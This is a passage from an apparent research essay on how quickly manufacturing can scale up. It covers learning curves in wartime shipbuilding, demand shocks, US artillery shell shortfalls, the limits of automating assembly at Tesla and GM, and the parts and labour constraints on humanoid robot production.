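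Managers may have known which cranes to buy because of their experience. The Commission's vice-chairman gave some support for this, telling Congress that requests often came from "everybody thinking of something new they wanted". But Thompson argues that the large investments at Calship were responses to bigger orders. The dates fit this explanation, since the January approval came on the same day as a contract for another 109 ships.

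Low productivity on the first ships also makes the later improvement look larger. Calship began building them before it had finished the yard, often using methods it later dropped. Thompson estimated that low productivity on roughly the first dozen ships could explain perhaps half of the later gain.

Shipyards gained some of this speed by sacrificing quality. More than a tenth of the Liberty fleet developed fractures, and Thompson found that ships built with fewer labour hours were more likely to crack. Bonuses for fast work had encouraged poor welding. Naval Gazing attributes more of the problem to design flaws, which minor changes largely fixed. Both could have contributed, since a weak design is less tolerant of poor welds, but design alone doesn't explain why ships built with fewer labour hours cracked more often.

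The 1997 draft concluded that learning explained almost none of the gain at Calship. The published version, Thompson (2001), is more cautious. It says that estimates of learning are sensitive to the new capital data, and that part of the gain came from lowering quality. The yards probably did learn, but by less than the 14% fall per doubling suggests.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, looked beyond ships. They collected 152 monthly series on labour productivity in ships, aircraft and vehicles, and unit costs for more than 500 military products. They wanted to separate experience from improvements that would have come with time anyway, such as better methods from other industries. Adding a time term to the learning curve gives

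cost = a × Q^(-b) × e^(-ct)

where Q is cumulative production, t is time, and b and c measure how much each one lowers the cost. In peacetime the two are hard to tell apart. If cumulative production grows steadily at rate g, then Q^(-b) becomes e^(-bgt), which has the same shape as the time term. Lower costs also attract more buyers, so cheapness may cause high production instead of the other way round.

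Both problems are smaller in wartime. Military need set most of the demand, and production rose, levelled off and fell, so experience did not grow steadily with time. Output of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring, but labour hours per car kept falling.

Lafond and colleagues found that, on average, experience and time contributed about equally to the fall in costs. A surge in orders would speed up only the part that depends on experience. Even that part may include the effect of new machinery, because they could not separate workers' skill from equipment that plants added as they made more. Costs fell steeply with experience for some products and hardly at all for others, so the average does little to predict the cost of any one product.

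### How much does a demand shock speed up production?

A demand shock is a sudden jump in demand that makes producers expand as fast as they can. Denain and Rivière (2026) compared six of them in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI. The second and third columns below show their figures for output as a multiple of the previous year's, before and after each shock. The last two columns are calculated from those figures.

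| Product | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Speed-up (after ÷ before) | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.24 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.74 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.45 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.65 | 5 months |
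| First-person-view drones, world, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.19 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière conclude that demand shocks multiply the yearly growth factor by about 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. Four of the six rows fit that range, while synthetic rubber is far above it and drones are below.

Leaving out the highest and lowest of the six cases makes the range look more certain than it is, though there are plausible reasons to exclude both. The United States had almost no synthetic rubber industry before the war, so its first plants produced enormous percentage growth. Building the industry still took four years, even with heavy government funding. The drone figure covers the whole world and probably greatly understates growth in Ukraine. Small workshops there began making these drones, which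 a pilot steers through an onboard camera, and production grew to more than 2 million a year.

The speed-up also depends heavily on how fast output was growing before the shock. American tank production had one of the shortest doubling times in the table, but its speed-up was only 1.74 because output was already growing quickly. If a product was growing by 10% a year, the speed-up range of 1.4 to 2.2 would raise its yearly multiplier to between 1.54 and 2.42, for a doubling time of about 9 to 19 months. With the same range, a new product that already doubles every year would double in about 6 to 8 months. Only American tanks, fighters and rubber reached that pace in these cases.

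Denain and Rivière are unsure whether the range is optimistic or pessimistic for robots. Wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made, which a robot company cannot do. But robots that could do most manual work might attract far more investment than any product in the table. The report also covers separately the parts and factories that robots would need.

All six surges relied on human workers, and no producer had general-purpose robots. The cases therefore give a rough idea of how fast output can grow while people build the factories and run most of the machines. Robots that could do this work might have eased the shortages of skilled labour in 1944, but the machine tools and metal that ran short earlier would still have taken time to make.

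### Artillery shells since 2022

The surge in artillery shell production after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had fewer of the wartime advantages, because the United States had not mobilised its economy and shells needed specialised plants. The Army aimed to raise monthly output of 155 mm shells from about 14,000 to 100,000 by October 2025. By March 2026 it had reached 36,000, according to a Pentagon inspector general's report described in Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026). Output grew by around 27% a year over about four years, well below the 70% in Epoch AI's table for the United States and Europe together.

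Estimates of the Army's capacity differ. In February 2026 an Army official put it at 56,000 shells a month, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Even that figure would mean capacity had grown only about 41% a year since 2022.

In the two main stages of making a shell, one plant forges and machines the steel body and another fills it with explosive. Four plants were supposed to make the metal parts, which the inspector general called "the limiting factor" for reaching the goal, according to Army Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155 mm ammo production* (2026).

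| Plant making metal shell parts | Planned per month | Actual, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |

The three working plants together made about 46,000 metal parts a month, 10,000 more than the number of finished shells. Filling may therefore have limited production more than metal parts did in March, or some of the parts may have gone into stock or to other buyers. The Army had also missed its goal for filling and packing shells. New and modernised plants should raise filling and packing capacity to 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, but the supply of metal parts would then keep production well below that level.

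The largest gap between plan and output was at Mesquite, a plant that cost the Army $469 million and opened in May 2024. The Army had promised high levels of automation. The operator, General Dynamics, adapted machinery designed for an older shell, the M107, to make the longer and heavier M795. Army officials knew this was risky, but the machinery was available and they expected adapting it to be faster than ordering new equipment. Nearly two years after opening, the plant had not made a single part that met the contract's specifications, according to *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026). General Dynamics now plans to replace the machinery and reportedly to invest $200 million of its own money.

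Scranton also fell short because it had trouble upgrading its equipment. A lack of working machinery limited production in both cases, as it had in much of American industry in 1940 and 1941. Neither more assemblers nor more automation would have helped much until the forging and machining lines could make good parts.

The Army now plans for Mesquite to make 20,000 parts a month instead of 30,000, and for other suppliers to make up most of the difference by December 2028. Peck (2026) reported in *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns* that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, found that the Pentagon has no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to what the military needs. Without one, suppliers may find it harder to decide how much capacity to build. Peck (2026) also reported in *US Army seeks manufacturers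 for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand* that in October 2026 the Army was looking for companies to make howitzer barrels because the government's only barrel plant might not keep up with demand.

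## Why is assembly harder to automate than other factory work?

The shell plant at Mesquite failed at forging and machining, which other factories automated decades ago. Final assembly, which puts finished parts together into a product, is even harder to automate. Most car plants use robots for nearly all their welding and painting, while people fit the wiring, hoses, seats and trim.

### Why robots welded and painted first

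Engineers program an ordinary industrial robot with a fixed sequence of positions and actions, which it repeats with little feedback from cameras or other sensors (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*). This works when the parts are rigid, arrive in the same place every time and need the same treatment.

Welding, painting, machining and circuit-board placement meet these conditions or come close. In a body shop, clamps hold the steel sheets in place, and a spot weld that lands a millimetre off still joins them. A spray gun never touches the car, so small position errors hardly affect the paint. A machine tool presses hard on the metal, but the workpiece is stiff and a fixture keeps it still. Circuit-board components arrive on reels of tape, all facing the same way, and the machine places each one with the same short downward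 movement. Welding and painting are also unpleasant and dangerous for people, which gave factories another reason to automate them first.

In final assembly, a worker might lean into a car body, pull a bundle of wires through a hole, find the right socket by touch and push until the plug clicks. A robot that follows recorded positions can fail at any of these steps.

### From one plug to a whole line

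Small position errors add up when a robot puts a plug into a socket. The arm may stop 0.1 mm from its target, the plug may sit 0.2 mm off-centre in the gripper, the fixture may hold the housing 0.2 mm out of place, and the socket may be 0.3 mm from its position in the drawing. If all four errors point the same way, the plug misses by 0.8 mm. If they are independent, the typical miss is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 0.4 mm. The robots that Kim and colleagues installed had to push cable tips into holes with only 0.3 to 0.6 mm of clearance, so they would often have failed if they had relied on recorded positions alone.

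A person who misses the hole when inserting a plug can feel its edge and slide the plug in. A robot has to control how hard it pushes and in which direction, while friction and the tightness of the fit are hard to see on camera. *Models Matter* (Voigt and Haddadin, 2026) tested robots on 22 insertion tasks with real plugs, keys and sockets. Robots that learned by trial and error, with little built-in knowledge of physics, succeeded in less than 6% of attempts on average. Adding more of that knowledge raised the average to 46%, but no version of this method got above 13% with a USB-C plug. In one set-up, the robots damaged 31 objects while learning. The paper also tested a controller that divides insertion into phases, such as approach, contact and alignment, and limits the contact forces. It learned each task in under an hour and succeeded every time in the final tests when given the hole's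 location.

Flexible parts are also hard to automate. The end of a cable, for example, moves whenever the cable bends. Fabric is even harder to handle, and Aitu, a Chinese maker of sewing robots, compares it to picking up tofu. Aitu's robots separate pieces of one type of fabric correctly 97% of the time, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026).

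A 97% success rate is low for a factory, because failures accumulate over many operations. If a product needs 200 operations and each succeeds 99.9% of the time, 82% of units have no faults. At 99% per operation, only 13% do. *AlphaNIST* (2026) measured a similar decline for robot controllers trained in simulation, which succeeded 99% of the time with one pair of parts to assemble but 84% with ten.

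Breakdowns also add up along an automated line. If 50 stations each work 99% of the time, with no stock of half-finished units between them, the whole line runs only about 61% of the time. A person at a station can often fix a misplaced part in seconds and keep the line moving.

Product variety makes all of this more expensive. A new model may need new grippers, fixtures, programs and tests at every robot station, whereas a new assembler at the Zhengzhou phone plant started work after a day of training. Even a robot that learns from examples needs some preparation. In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026), Siemens engineers recorded about 10 hours of examples to adapt an already trained robot model to the single job of putting a bag of accessories into a box.

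### Fewer parts, fewer operations

Engineers can remove some of these difficulties by changing the product, a practice called design for assembly. For each part, they ask whether it has to move relative to its neighbours, be made of a different material from them, or be separate so that the product can be assembled or repaired. If none of these applies, they try to merge the part with another or remove it.

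Attaching a cover with four screws and four washers takes 13 operations, nine to pick up and place the parts and four to tighten the screws. A cover that snaps into place takes one. If each operation succeeds 99.9% of the time, switching to the snap-on cover cuts the failure rate from 1.3% to 0.1%.

Tesla used this approach for the Model 3, its first mass-market electric car. Tesla (2018) told shareholders that general assembly took fewer than 50 steps, about 70% fewer than on a conventional line. Every Model 3 used the same body frame, whereas the Model S had more than 80 versions. Tesla later replaced more than 70 parts of the rear underbody with two or three castings, according to Lean Blog's *Toyota vs. Tesla*.

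Simpler products are also quicker to assemble by hand, so design for assembly can weaken the financial case for robots. If a redesign halves the labour at a station, it also halves the wages a robot could save.

### When does a robot cell pay for itself?

Suppose an assembly station runs two shifts of 2,000 hours a year, with one worker on each shift. At $30 an hour with benefits, labour costs $120,000 a year. A robot cell costs $240,000 to buy, equip and program, plus $20,000 a year per shift for maintenance, power and part of a worker's time to load it. These are round assumptions, and real costs vary widely.

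The example also assumes that the cell replaces one worker per shift, which is plausible for the soldering job that Kim and colleagues automated at a Korean motor factory. An experienced worker took 141 seconds per motor and the robot took 159. But workers there get a ten-minute break every hour, so a worker finishes about 21 motors an hour, while a robot running without breaks finishes between 22 and 23.

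Suppose a robot cell costs $240,000 and saves $80,000 a year, so it pays for itself in three years. If the product stays the same for five years, the factory gains $160,000. But if the model changes every year, and each change costs $100,000 for new grippers, fixtures, programming and testing, the four changes turn that gain into a $240,000 loss.

| Station | Yearly saving | Cost of model changes | Gain after five years |
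|---|---|---|---|
| Two shifts, same model throughout | $80,000 | $0 | $160,000 |
| Two shifts, new model every year | $80,000 | $400,000 | −$240,000 |
| One shift, same model throughout | $40,000 | $0 | −$40,000 |
| Three shifts, new model every year | $120,000 | $400,000 | −$40,000 |
| Two shifts, new model every year at $20,000 per change | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |

With two shifts and a new model every year, the robot cell is profitable only if each model change costs less than $40,000. At $100,000 per change, the factory would only break even if the cell itself were free. Cheaper robot arms would therefore help this factory less than software that adapts quickly to new parts.

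Wages matter just as much. One Chinese phone plant offered temporary workers $4.20 an hour. At that rate, labour for both shifts would cost $16,800 a year, less than the $40,000 for running the cell, though upkeep would also be cheaper in China.

This calculation is for a single factory. If every factory in a country automated at once, competition for technicians and programmers would probably make each model change cost more.

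### Tesla's Model 3 line

Tesla planned to automate much of the Model 3's final assembly, as well as its welding and painting. In July 2017 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said Tesla would make 20,000 Model 3s that December, or about 4,500 a week, according to Fortune (2018). The table compares output with Tesla's targets, using figures from Fortune, Tesla and Korosec's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits ‘Humans Are Underrated’* (2018).

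| Period | Target | Cars made |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2017 | about 1,600 | 260 |
| December 2017 | 20,000 | fewer than 2,425, the total for October to December |
| One week at the end of March 2018 | 2,500 | 2,020 |
| Last week of June 2018 | 5,000 | 5,031 |

For months, Tesla's main bottleneck was the line that made battery modules. Tesla got past it by improving the original equipment and adding semi-automated lines. It also scrapped a complex network of conveyor belts and temporarily returned workers to parts of the module line, the system for moving materials, and two steps of general assembly.

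In the *TSLA Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), Musk described Tesla's worst machine, a robot with a camera that placed fibreglass mats on top of the battery pack. It often failed to pick up the mats or put them in the wrong place, which stopped the line. Employing technicians to keep it running cost far more than employing people to place the mats. When Tesla tested a car without the mats, the cabin was no noisier, so the company removed them from the design.

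General assembly was then at risk of becoming the next constraint. Tesla (2018) told shareholders that the main line's hundreds of robotic lifters, which delivered parts, broke down too often. The company quickly built another line with a simpler layout, like the one for its older cars. According to Tesla (2018), this line made about a fifth of the Model 3s in the last week of June. Without those roughly 1,000 cars, Tesla would have missed the target.

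The new line's production costs and quality were about the same as the main line's. General assembly, excluding the parts, made up only about 3% of the cost of the car, so Tesla had delayed a very popular car for a saving of at most about 3%.

A more adaptable robot might have handled the mats, but only a design change could show that the car didn't need them. The problems with the conveyors and lifters look more like failures of process design, because Tesla installed too much untested equipment at once. Doug Field, Tesla's vice-president of engineering, told analysts that software changes alone had produced large gains in speed. AI that can write control software and simulate a production line could therefore help with some of these problems, even if the robots became no more dexterous.

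Automation succeeded in much of Tesla's plant. Welding, painting and battery pack assembly stayed highly automated, and one fully automated part of the module line reached a rate of 3,000 cars a week. Gardner Business Media's *Tesla Dials Back on Factory Automation* reports that analysts at Bernstein, an investment firm, advised manufacturers to stabilise a process before automating it. The article also cites Musk's view that production of Tesla's older models was easier to scale because the company could add labour hours.

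### General Motors in the 1980s

General Motors (GM) had learned a similar lesson more than 30 years earlier, when its chairman, Roger Smith, wanted to catch up with Japanese carmakers by replacing people with robots. Estimates of what GM spent vary, partly because they count different things. Helper and Henderson (2014) put it at more than $45 billion from 1980 to 1985, including the purchase of other companies. Tuck School of Business' *GM and the Great Automation Solution* quotes GM's finance chief as saying in 1986 that GM had spent $45 billion on its whole car business since 1980. Lean Blog estimates that Smith's automation drive cost $90 billion. Robots and their software probably accounted for much less than any of these totals.

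GM's Hamtramck plant in Detroit cost $500 million and opened in 1985 with 260 robots and 50 automated carts, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *GM's Plants*. Morris, in *Highly Automated Tesla Model 3 Production Ramp Just Too Highly Automated*, quotes a 1994 book on the problems that followed. Carts wandered off course, and painting robots sprayed each other, so GM had to truck cars to a 57-year-old plant for repainting. When one welding machine stopped, the whole line stopped, and workers waited while managers called in the contractor's technicians. Robots also fitted Buick bumpers to Cadillacs, according to Lean Blog (2016).

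The robots made the bumper mistake because they could not tell the two models apart, and today's camera software could probably have prevented it. Most of the other problems came from how GM planned the plant. It had too little spare equipment, and despite a warning from a Toyota adviser, it started with untested machines and a new workforce. These problems made the production ramp much slower, but they were not permanent, since IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* featured Hamtramck in 1991.

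GM also had a plant that did well without a large investment in robots. In 1984, GM reopened a closed factory in Fremont, California, as a joint venture with Toyota called NUMMI. Toyota managed the plant, and 99% of the assembly workers had worked there for GM. The old plant had been one of GM's least productive, but Helper and Henderson report that NUMMI reached productivity and quality comparable to Toyota's plants in Japan. The possible labour savings were large. In 1986, a standard set of assembly tasks took 31 hours at GM's plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, and 16 at Toyota's Takaoka plant.

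Better management may not explain all of NUMMI's improvement, since the plant also switched to a different car, based on a Toyota design. Still, the same workers became far more productive without Hamtramck's machinery, so a shortage of robots had not held them back. Tesla later bought the building and made the Model 3 there.

### The jobs left in automated plants

Automation works well in many factories where people do the few tasks that are hard for machines. At the robot maker Neuromeka's Korean motor factory, machines already wound the coils, welded the motor cores and coated the circuit boards. One operator watched the coating machine, soldered three cables to each motor by hand and tested the finished motors. A robot now solders the cables, while the operator loads parts, removes and tests the motors, and fixes occasional mistakes.

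Car plants divide the work similarly. At BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, robots weld sheet-metal parts together, but a person normally loads the parts from racks into the welding fixture, according to heise online's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s*.

Xiaomi, a Chinese phone company that also makes electric cars, has been testing humanoid robots on work still done by hand in its car plant. Their tasks include loading nuts at a fastening station, sorting flexible side panels for the centre console, and folding empty parts bins, according to TechNode (2026). Much of the remaining work involves taking loose or flexible parts from a container and presenting them to a machine.

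### What learned control has changed

Robots that learn from examples or practice can now do some of these jobs on real production lines. The table gives results from Kim and colleagues, Xinhua and TechNode.

| Task | Robot's time | Worker's time | Reliability of the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting and soldering motor cables, Korea | 159 seconds | 141 seconds | 322 of 324 operations succeeded |
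| Tapping holes in seat-belt parts, China | 12.9 seconds at best | about 18 seconds | not reported |
| Trial at an electronics manufacturer, China | about 12.6 seconds | not reported | no errors in 2,283 tasks |
| Loading nuts at Xiaomi's car plant | not reported | not reported | 98%, against about 99% for workers |

The trial with no errors lasted eight hours. Its 2,283 successes suggest an error rate below about 0.13%, which would be good enough for many stations, at least while conditions stay the same. Xiaomi's robots improved from a 90.2% success rate to 98% in four months, but they still failed about once in 50 attempts.

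Figure, an American company, supplied the humanoid robots that loaded sheet metal at BMW. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that they placed more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours. At three parts per car, that is about 150 seconds of running time per car, compared with a target of 84 seconds that Assembly Magazine reports. The robots may have spent some of the extra time waiting for the line. BMW later tried humanoids on moving parts from containers to trolleys. In August 2026, its logistics chief at the plant said they were "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*.

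Voigt and Haddadin also automated four complete assembly jobs for manufacturers. They project that two arms running around the clock would produce 150% to 200% of a worker's daily output. If the worker does an eight-hour shift, each arm works at 25% to 33% of human speed. Slow robots can still be worth buying because they can work at night, but a factory needs more of them to produce at the same rate.

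Robots have improved mainly by tolerating more variation. In *Simulation-based Learning of Electrical Cabinet Assembly Using Robot Skills* (2026), a robot fitted terminals to a metal rail in 1,034 trials, with the rail up to 5 mm out of place and turned by up to 8 degrees. For the first terminal tested, the success rate fell only at the largest rotations. If robots can cope with errors of that size, factories need fewer precise fixtures, and each model change should cost less.

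Setting up a robot still takes a lot of engineering. Kim and colleagues needed less than 20 minutes of training data for each task, but they spent over a year developing the system and fitting it into the line. They used ordinary programmed movements wherever those worked and learned control for the difficult steps. A sensor under the motor detects when a cable is stuck, and the robot pulls back a few millimetres and tries again. With the same amount of data, a large general-purpose robot model did worse at inserting cables than conventional programming.

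It is unclear whether better general models will remove the need for this kind of specialised engineering. Voigt and Haddadin argue that more training will not help unless the software represents the physics of contact in some form, though they accept that robots might learn this representation. *AlphaNIST* provides some evidence that they can. Controllers trained separately for each task almost never threaded a small nut or inserted a 4 mm peg, but one controller trained on many assembly tasks learned to do both, and succeeded 98.2% of the time across all tasks in training. However, it learned in simulation, which doesn't fully capture friction or how materials bend.

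Even a robot that works well may not increase a factory's output. At the motor factory, automating soldering let coating, soldering and testing happen at the same time, which Kim and colleagues estimate raised the output of that stage by 81% to 99%. They put the gain for the whole factory at only about 5%, because they added up the time for every step as if the steps happened one after another. If all the stations run at once, as on the pump line, the gain depends on whether the soldering stage was the bottleneck.

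## What limits the production of robots now?

Denain and Rivière estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that the world's gearbox makers could have supplied parts for roughly 30 times as many. Humanoids are a single product in early growth, so their makers can still draw workers and parts from much larger industries. The main obstacles in 2026 have been that the robots wear out too quickly and cannot yet do much useful work. If robots improve, parts could become the main limit on production within a few years. A shortage of assembly workers is less likely, at least in China.

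### Who is making them?

Other estimates of world output of humanoid robots in 2025 range from 13,000 to 18,000, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). Bank of America's analysts, who gave the highest estimate, counted only 2,500 for 2024. Denain and Rivière find that output doubled about every six months between 2022 and 2025. Output of more established robots is larger but grows more slowly. Factories made about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, and at the recent pace annual output would take eight years to double.

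Chinese companies make about 90% of humanoids. The table compares what some of the best-known makers have produced with what they plan to produce. It combines figures from Interesting Engineering, Denain and Rivière, and Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The output figure for Tesla's Optimus robot comes from the technology news site The Information, as cited in Lambert's *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (2026).

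| Company | Robots made or shipped | Planned yearly capacity |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, China | 9,700 shipped from January to June 2026 | not given |
| Unitree, China | more than 5,500 shipped in 2025 | not given |
| UBTech, China | about 1,000 of its Walker S2 model by the end of 2025 | 5,000 in 2026 |
| Figure, United States | about 150 shipped in 2025 | not given |
| Agility, United States | about 150 shipped in 2025 | 10,000 |
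| 1X, United States and Norway | no confirmed deliveries by July 2026 | about 10,000 |
| Tesla, United States | several hundred a week in August 2026 | 1 million |

AgiBot built its 10,000th humanoid at the end of March 2026 and had made 20,000 in total by September, an average of around 400 a week between those dates. Tesla reportedly built Optimus robots at about the same rate in August. AgiBot shipped its robots to customers, while Tesla kept nearly all of the ones it built.

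World totals for 2026 depend on what counts as a humanoid. According to the research firm Counterpoint, AgiBot's shipments made up 43.1% of the market in the first half of the year, which implies a total of about 22,500 robots. EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) cites a count of 36,000 from the consultancy Frost & Sullivan. That count includes small, wheeled and pre-programmed models, and only 6,000 of the robots were full-size humanoids with AI that lets them act on what they sense.

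Counterpoint's figure fits the earlier trend well. If output doubles every six months, 16,000 robots in 2025 would be followed by about 21,000 in the first half of 2026. No shortage had visibly slowed production by then, though the industry was still so small that a few large orders could change the trend.

### How gearboxes limit output

Each joint of a humanoid needs an actuator, which combines a motor, gearing and sensors. Actuators make up 40% to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. The motors are fairly easy to buy because electric cars and industrial machines use similar ones. It is harder to get the reducers, precision gearboxes that slow a motor's rotation and increase its turning force. A humanoid contains 20 to 40 reducers, depending on the design.

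Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots the existing supply of each part could support:

ceiling = yearly world output of the part ÷ number of parts in each robot

They apply this to a fairly simple humanoid without very dexterous hands.

| Type of reducer | Typical use | World output a year | Number per robot | Ceiling, robots a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | thighs and other joints that carry weight | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
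| Cycloidal | elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | wrists and other tight spaces | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

Every robot needs all three types of reducer, so the type in shortest supply limits how many robots can be built, as on the pump line. Suppliers would have to double their output of both planetary and cycloidal reducers to allow a million robots a year, and make more of all three types to go beyond that.

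Supplies of other parts would allow more robots to be built. Existing supplies of torque sensors and precise position sensors would each be enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year, and servo motors for about 4.5 million. A million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of the 7 billion cameras made each year.

The ceiling of 500,000 humanoids is too high in one respect, because it assumes that humanoid makers get every reducer in the world. Makers of robotic arms and other machines also need reducers, though humanoid makers could try to outbid them. If those other buyers kept 80% of the supply, the ceiling would fall to 100,000 humanoids, which the industry could reach in 2027 if production kept doubling every six months.

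The ceiling on robot production also depends on the robot's design. More dexterous hands need many more actuators. McKinsey counts 28 in the body of Tesla's Optimus and 50 across both hands, while Denain and Rivière put the number at about 50 in each hand, twice as many. They expect that widespread use of such hands could multiply the number of reducers per robot by three or more. Finger joints also need much smaller reducers than other joints, and existing suppliers may not be able to make these in quantity. However, a warehouse robot might need only a simple gripper, and better software has already allowed robots with simple grippers to do precise work.

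Suppliers are also expanding. Denain and Rivière expect current plans to double reducer output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030. The Chinese company Leaderdrive is investing in capacity for another million strain wave reducers a year, according to Interesting Engineering. That would be enough for about 83,000 humanoids a year, at 12 reducers per robot.

McKinsey is less optimistic about strain wave reducers because they require special tools, precise measuring equipment and long approval tests. Denain and Rivière point out that reducers do not need the clean rooms and nanometre precision of computer chips. The two views can be compatible because Denain and Rivière consider what suppliers could do with almost unlimited orders, while McKinsey describes suppliers whose customers cannot yet promise to buy much.

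### Grinding machines, sensors and magnets

The supply of reducers depends on precision grinding machines, which are slow to make. Gear teeth have to fit together to within a few micrometres. Makers usually harden the steel and then grind it to its final shape, because hardening distorts the metal and hardened steel is difficult to cut. A supplier that wants to double its output needs more of these machines and people who can set them up. Denain and Rivière's ceilings are for parts, so they don't show how many more parts the existing machines could make.

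Planetary roller screws need the same kind of work. They turn a motor's rotation into a straight push, which is useful in a robot's legs, and their threaded rollers carry heavy loads. McKinsey considers them a more acute risk than reducers because few companies make them, deliveries are slow and there are few substitutes. American arms makers faced a similar problem in 1941, when they had orders and workers but had to wait for machine tools.

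Skilled labour may more directly limit the production of force sensors, which measure how hard a robot is pushing and in which direction. McKinsey reports that the most capable type needs careful calibration and that its makers have automated little of this work. A shortage of technicians at a sensor company could therefore delay even a fully automated robot assembly line.

The motors also need strong permanent magnets made from neodymium, iron and boron. Neodymium is a rare earth, one of a group of metals that are difficult to separate. China mines about 69% of the world's rare earths and has about 90% of the capacity for refining them and processing magnets. Its government requires export licences for some of these materials, so a foreign robot maker with the money and a willing supplier may still have to wait for permission. According to McKinsey, Musk has said that a magnet shortage affected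 Optimus production.

As with Nexperia's chips, the magnets exist but some factories cannot get them. Chinese robot makers can buy magnets at home, so the export controls may do more to keep production in China than to reduce the world total, at least while Chinese factories have room to expand.

### Factories and the people to run them

According to Denain and Rivière, a new factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months to build, and 6 to 9 at best. Their best-case example is Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, which started trial production eight months after construction began. In most Western countries, building a factory takes two years or more. Western companies can save time by converting old car plants, which takes 6 to 10 months in the United States.

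Tesla took slightly less time to start making robots in a converted part of its Fremont plant in California. It stopped making the Model S and Model X there in early May 2026 and reported the first production-quality Optimus robots in October, less than six months later. A converted plant can still take much longer to reach its planned production rate.

To estimate how much factory space robots would need, Denain and Rivière start from RoboFab, a plant in Oregon where Agility makes its Digit robot. RoboFab has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assume it will reach 60% of that target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year. Car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, so the assumption seems reasonable. At that rate, ten million robots a year would need 110 million square feet, or about 20 very large factories.

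They estimate the workforce differently, starting from the assumption that each of the 20 factories takes 2,000 people to build, or 40,000 in total. Running a battery plant takes about as many people as building it, and running a car plant takes two to three times as many as building it. These ratios give 40,000 to 120,000 operators.

But Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab. If the larger factories had the same number of people per square foot, they would employ nearly 800,000. For comparison, official American statistics on hours worked imply that a $40,000 car takes about 62 hours of work. The table assumes that each person works 2,000 hours a year.

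| Basis for the estimate | Robots per worker each year | Workers for 10 million robots a year |
|---|---|---|
| RoboFab, at 60% of its target | about 13 | nearly 800,000 |
| RoboFab, at its full target | 20 | 500,000 |
| American car assembly | about 32 | 310,000 |
| Denain and Rivière's high estimate | 83 | 120,000 |
| Denain and Rivière's low estimate | 250 | 40,000 |

Denain and Rivière accept that RoboFab's staffing implies a higher number and attribute the difference to economies of scale. This is plausible. A small plant needs engineers, managers and repair technicians, whose work a large plant could spread over many more robots. A small plant may also do by hand what a faster line would automate. RoboFab's 500 people may also include some who do not build robots.

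Learning could also close much of the gap. Going from 16,000 robots a year to 10 million takes a little over nine doublings. If each doubling cut labour hours by 20%, the 800,000 workers would fall to about 100,000. If each cut them by 14%, as at the Calship yard, the number would fall to about 200,000. The Calship figure probably overstates the effect of learning alone.

Still, 40,000 looks too low. It would mean about eight hours of work per robot, roughly an eighth of what an American car takes, for a product that nobody has yet made in large numbers. The number of builders also doesn't reliably predict the number of operators, because a highly automated plant can take a lot of work to build and few people to run. Between 100,000 and 300,000 seems more likely for a mature industry, and the first factories would need more people per robot.

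China could supply any of these numbers of workers. Even 800,000 people is less than 1% of its manufacturing workforce, or about four times the peak workforce at Foxconn's phone plant in Zhengzhou. In the United States, 800,000 would be about 6% of all manufacturing workers, and hiring them would take years and push up wages, while 120,000 would be under 1%. Tesla has had no trouble staffing Optimus production so far because it moved workers and engineers from its old car lines.

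Many more people would work on the parts. McKinsey gives $20,000 as a widely cited long-term target for the cost of parts per robot, so making 10 million robots a year would take $200 billion of parts. Wages make up 47% of the value American manufacturers add. If they made up the same share of the cost of parts, counted along the whole supply chain, they would come to $94 billion. That would pay about 7 million people at $13,000 a year, one estimate of what a Chinese production worker earns. The true number would be lower if many of them were well-paid engineers. Even so, robot production would by then be drawing a noticeable number of workers from other industries, and it would matter more that a whole economy, unlike a single industry, cannot hire from elsewhere.

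### Optimus in 2026

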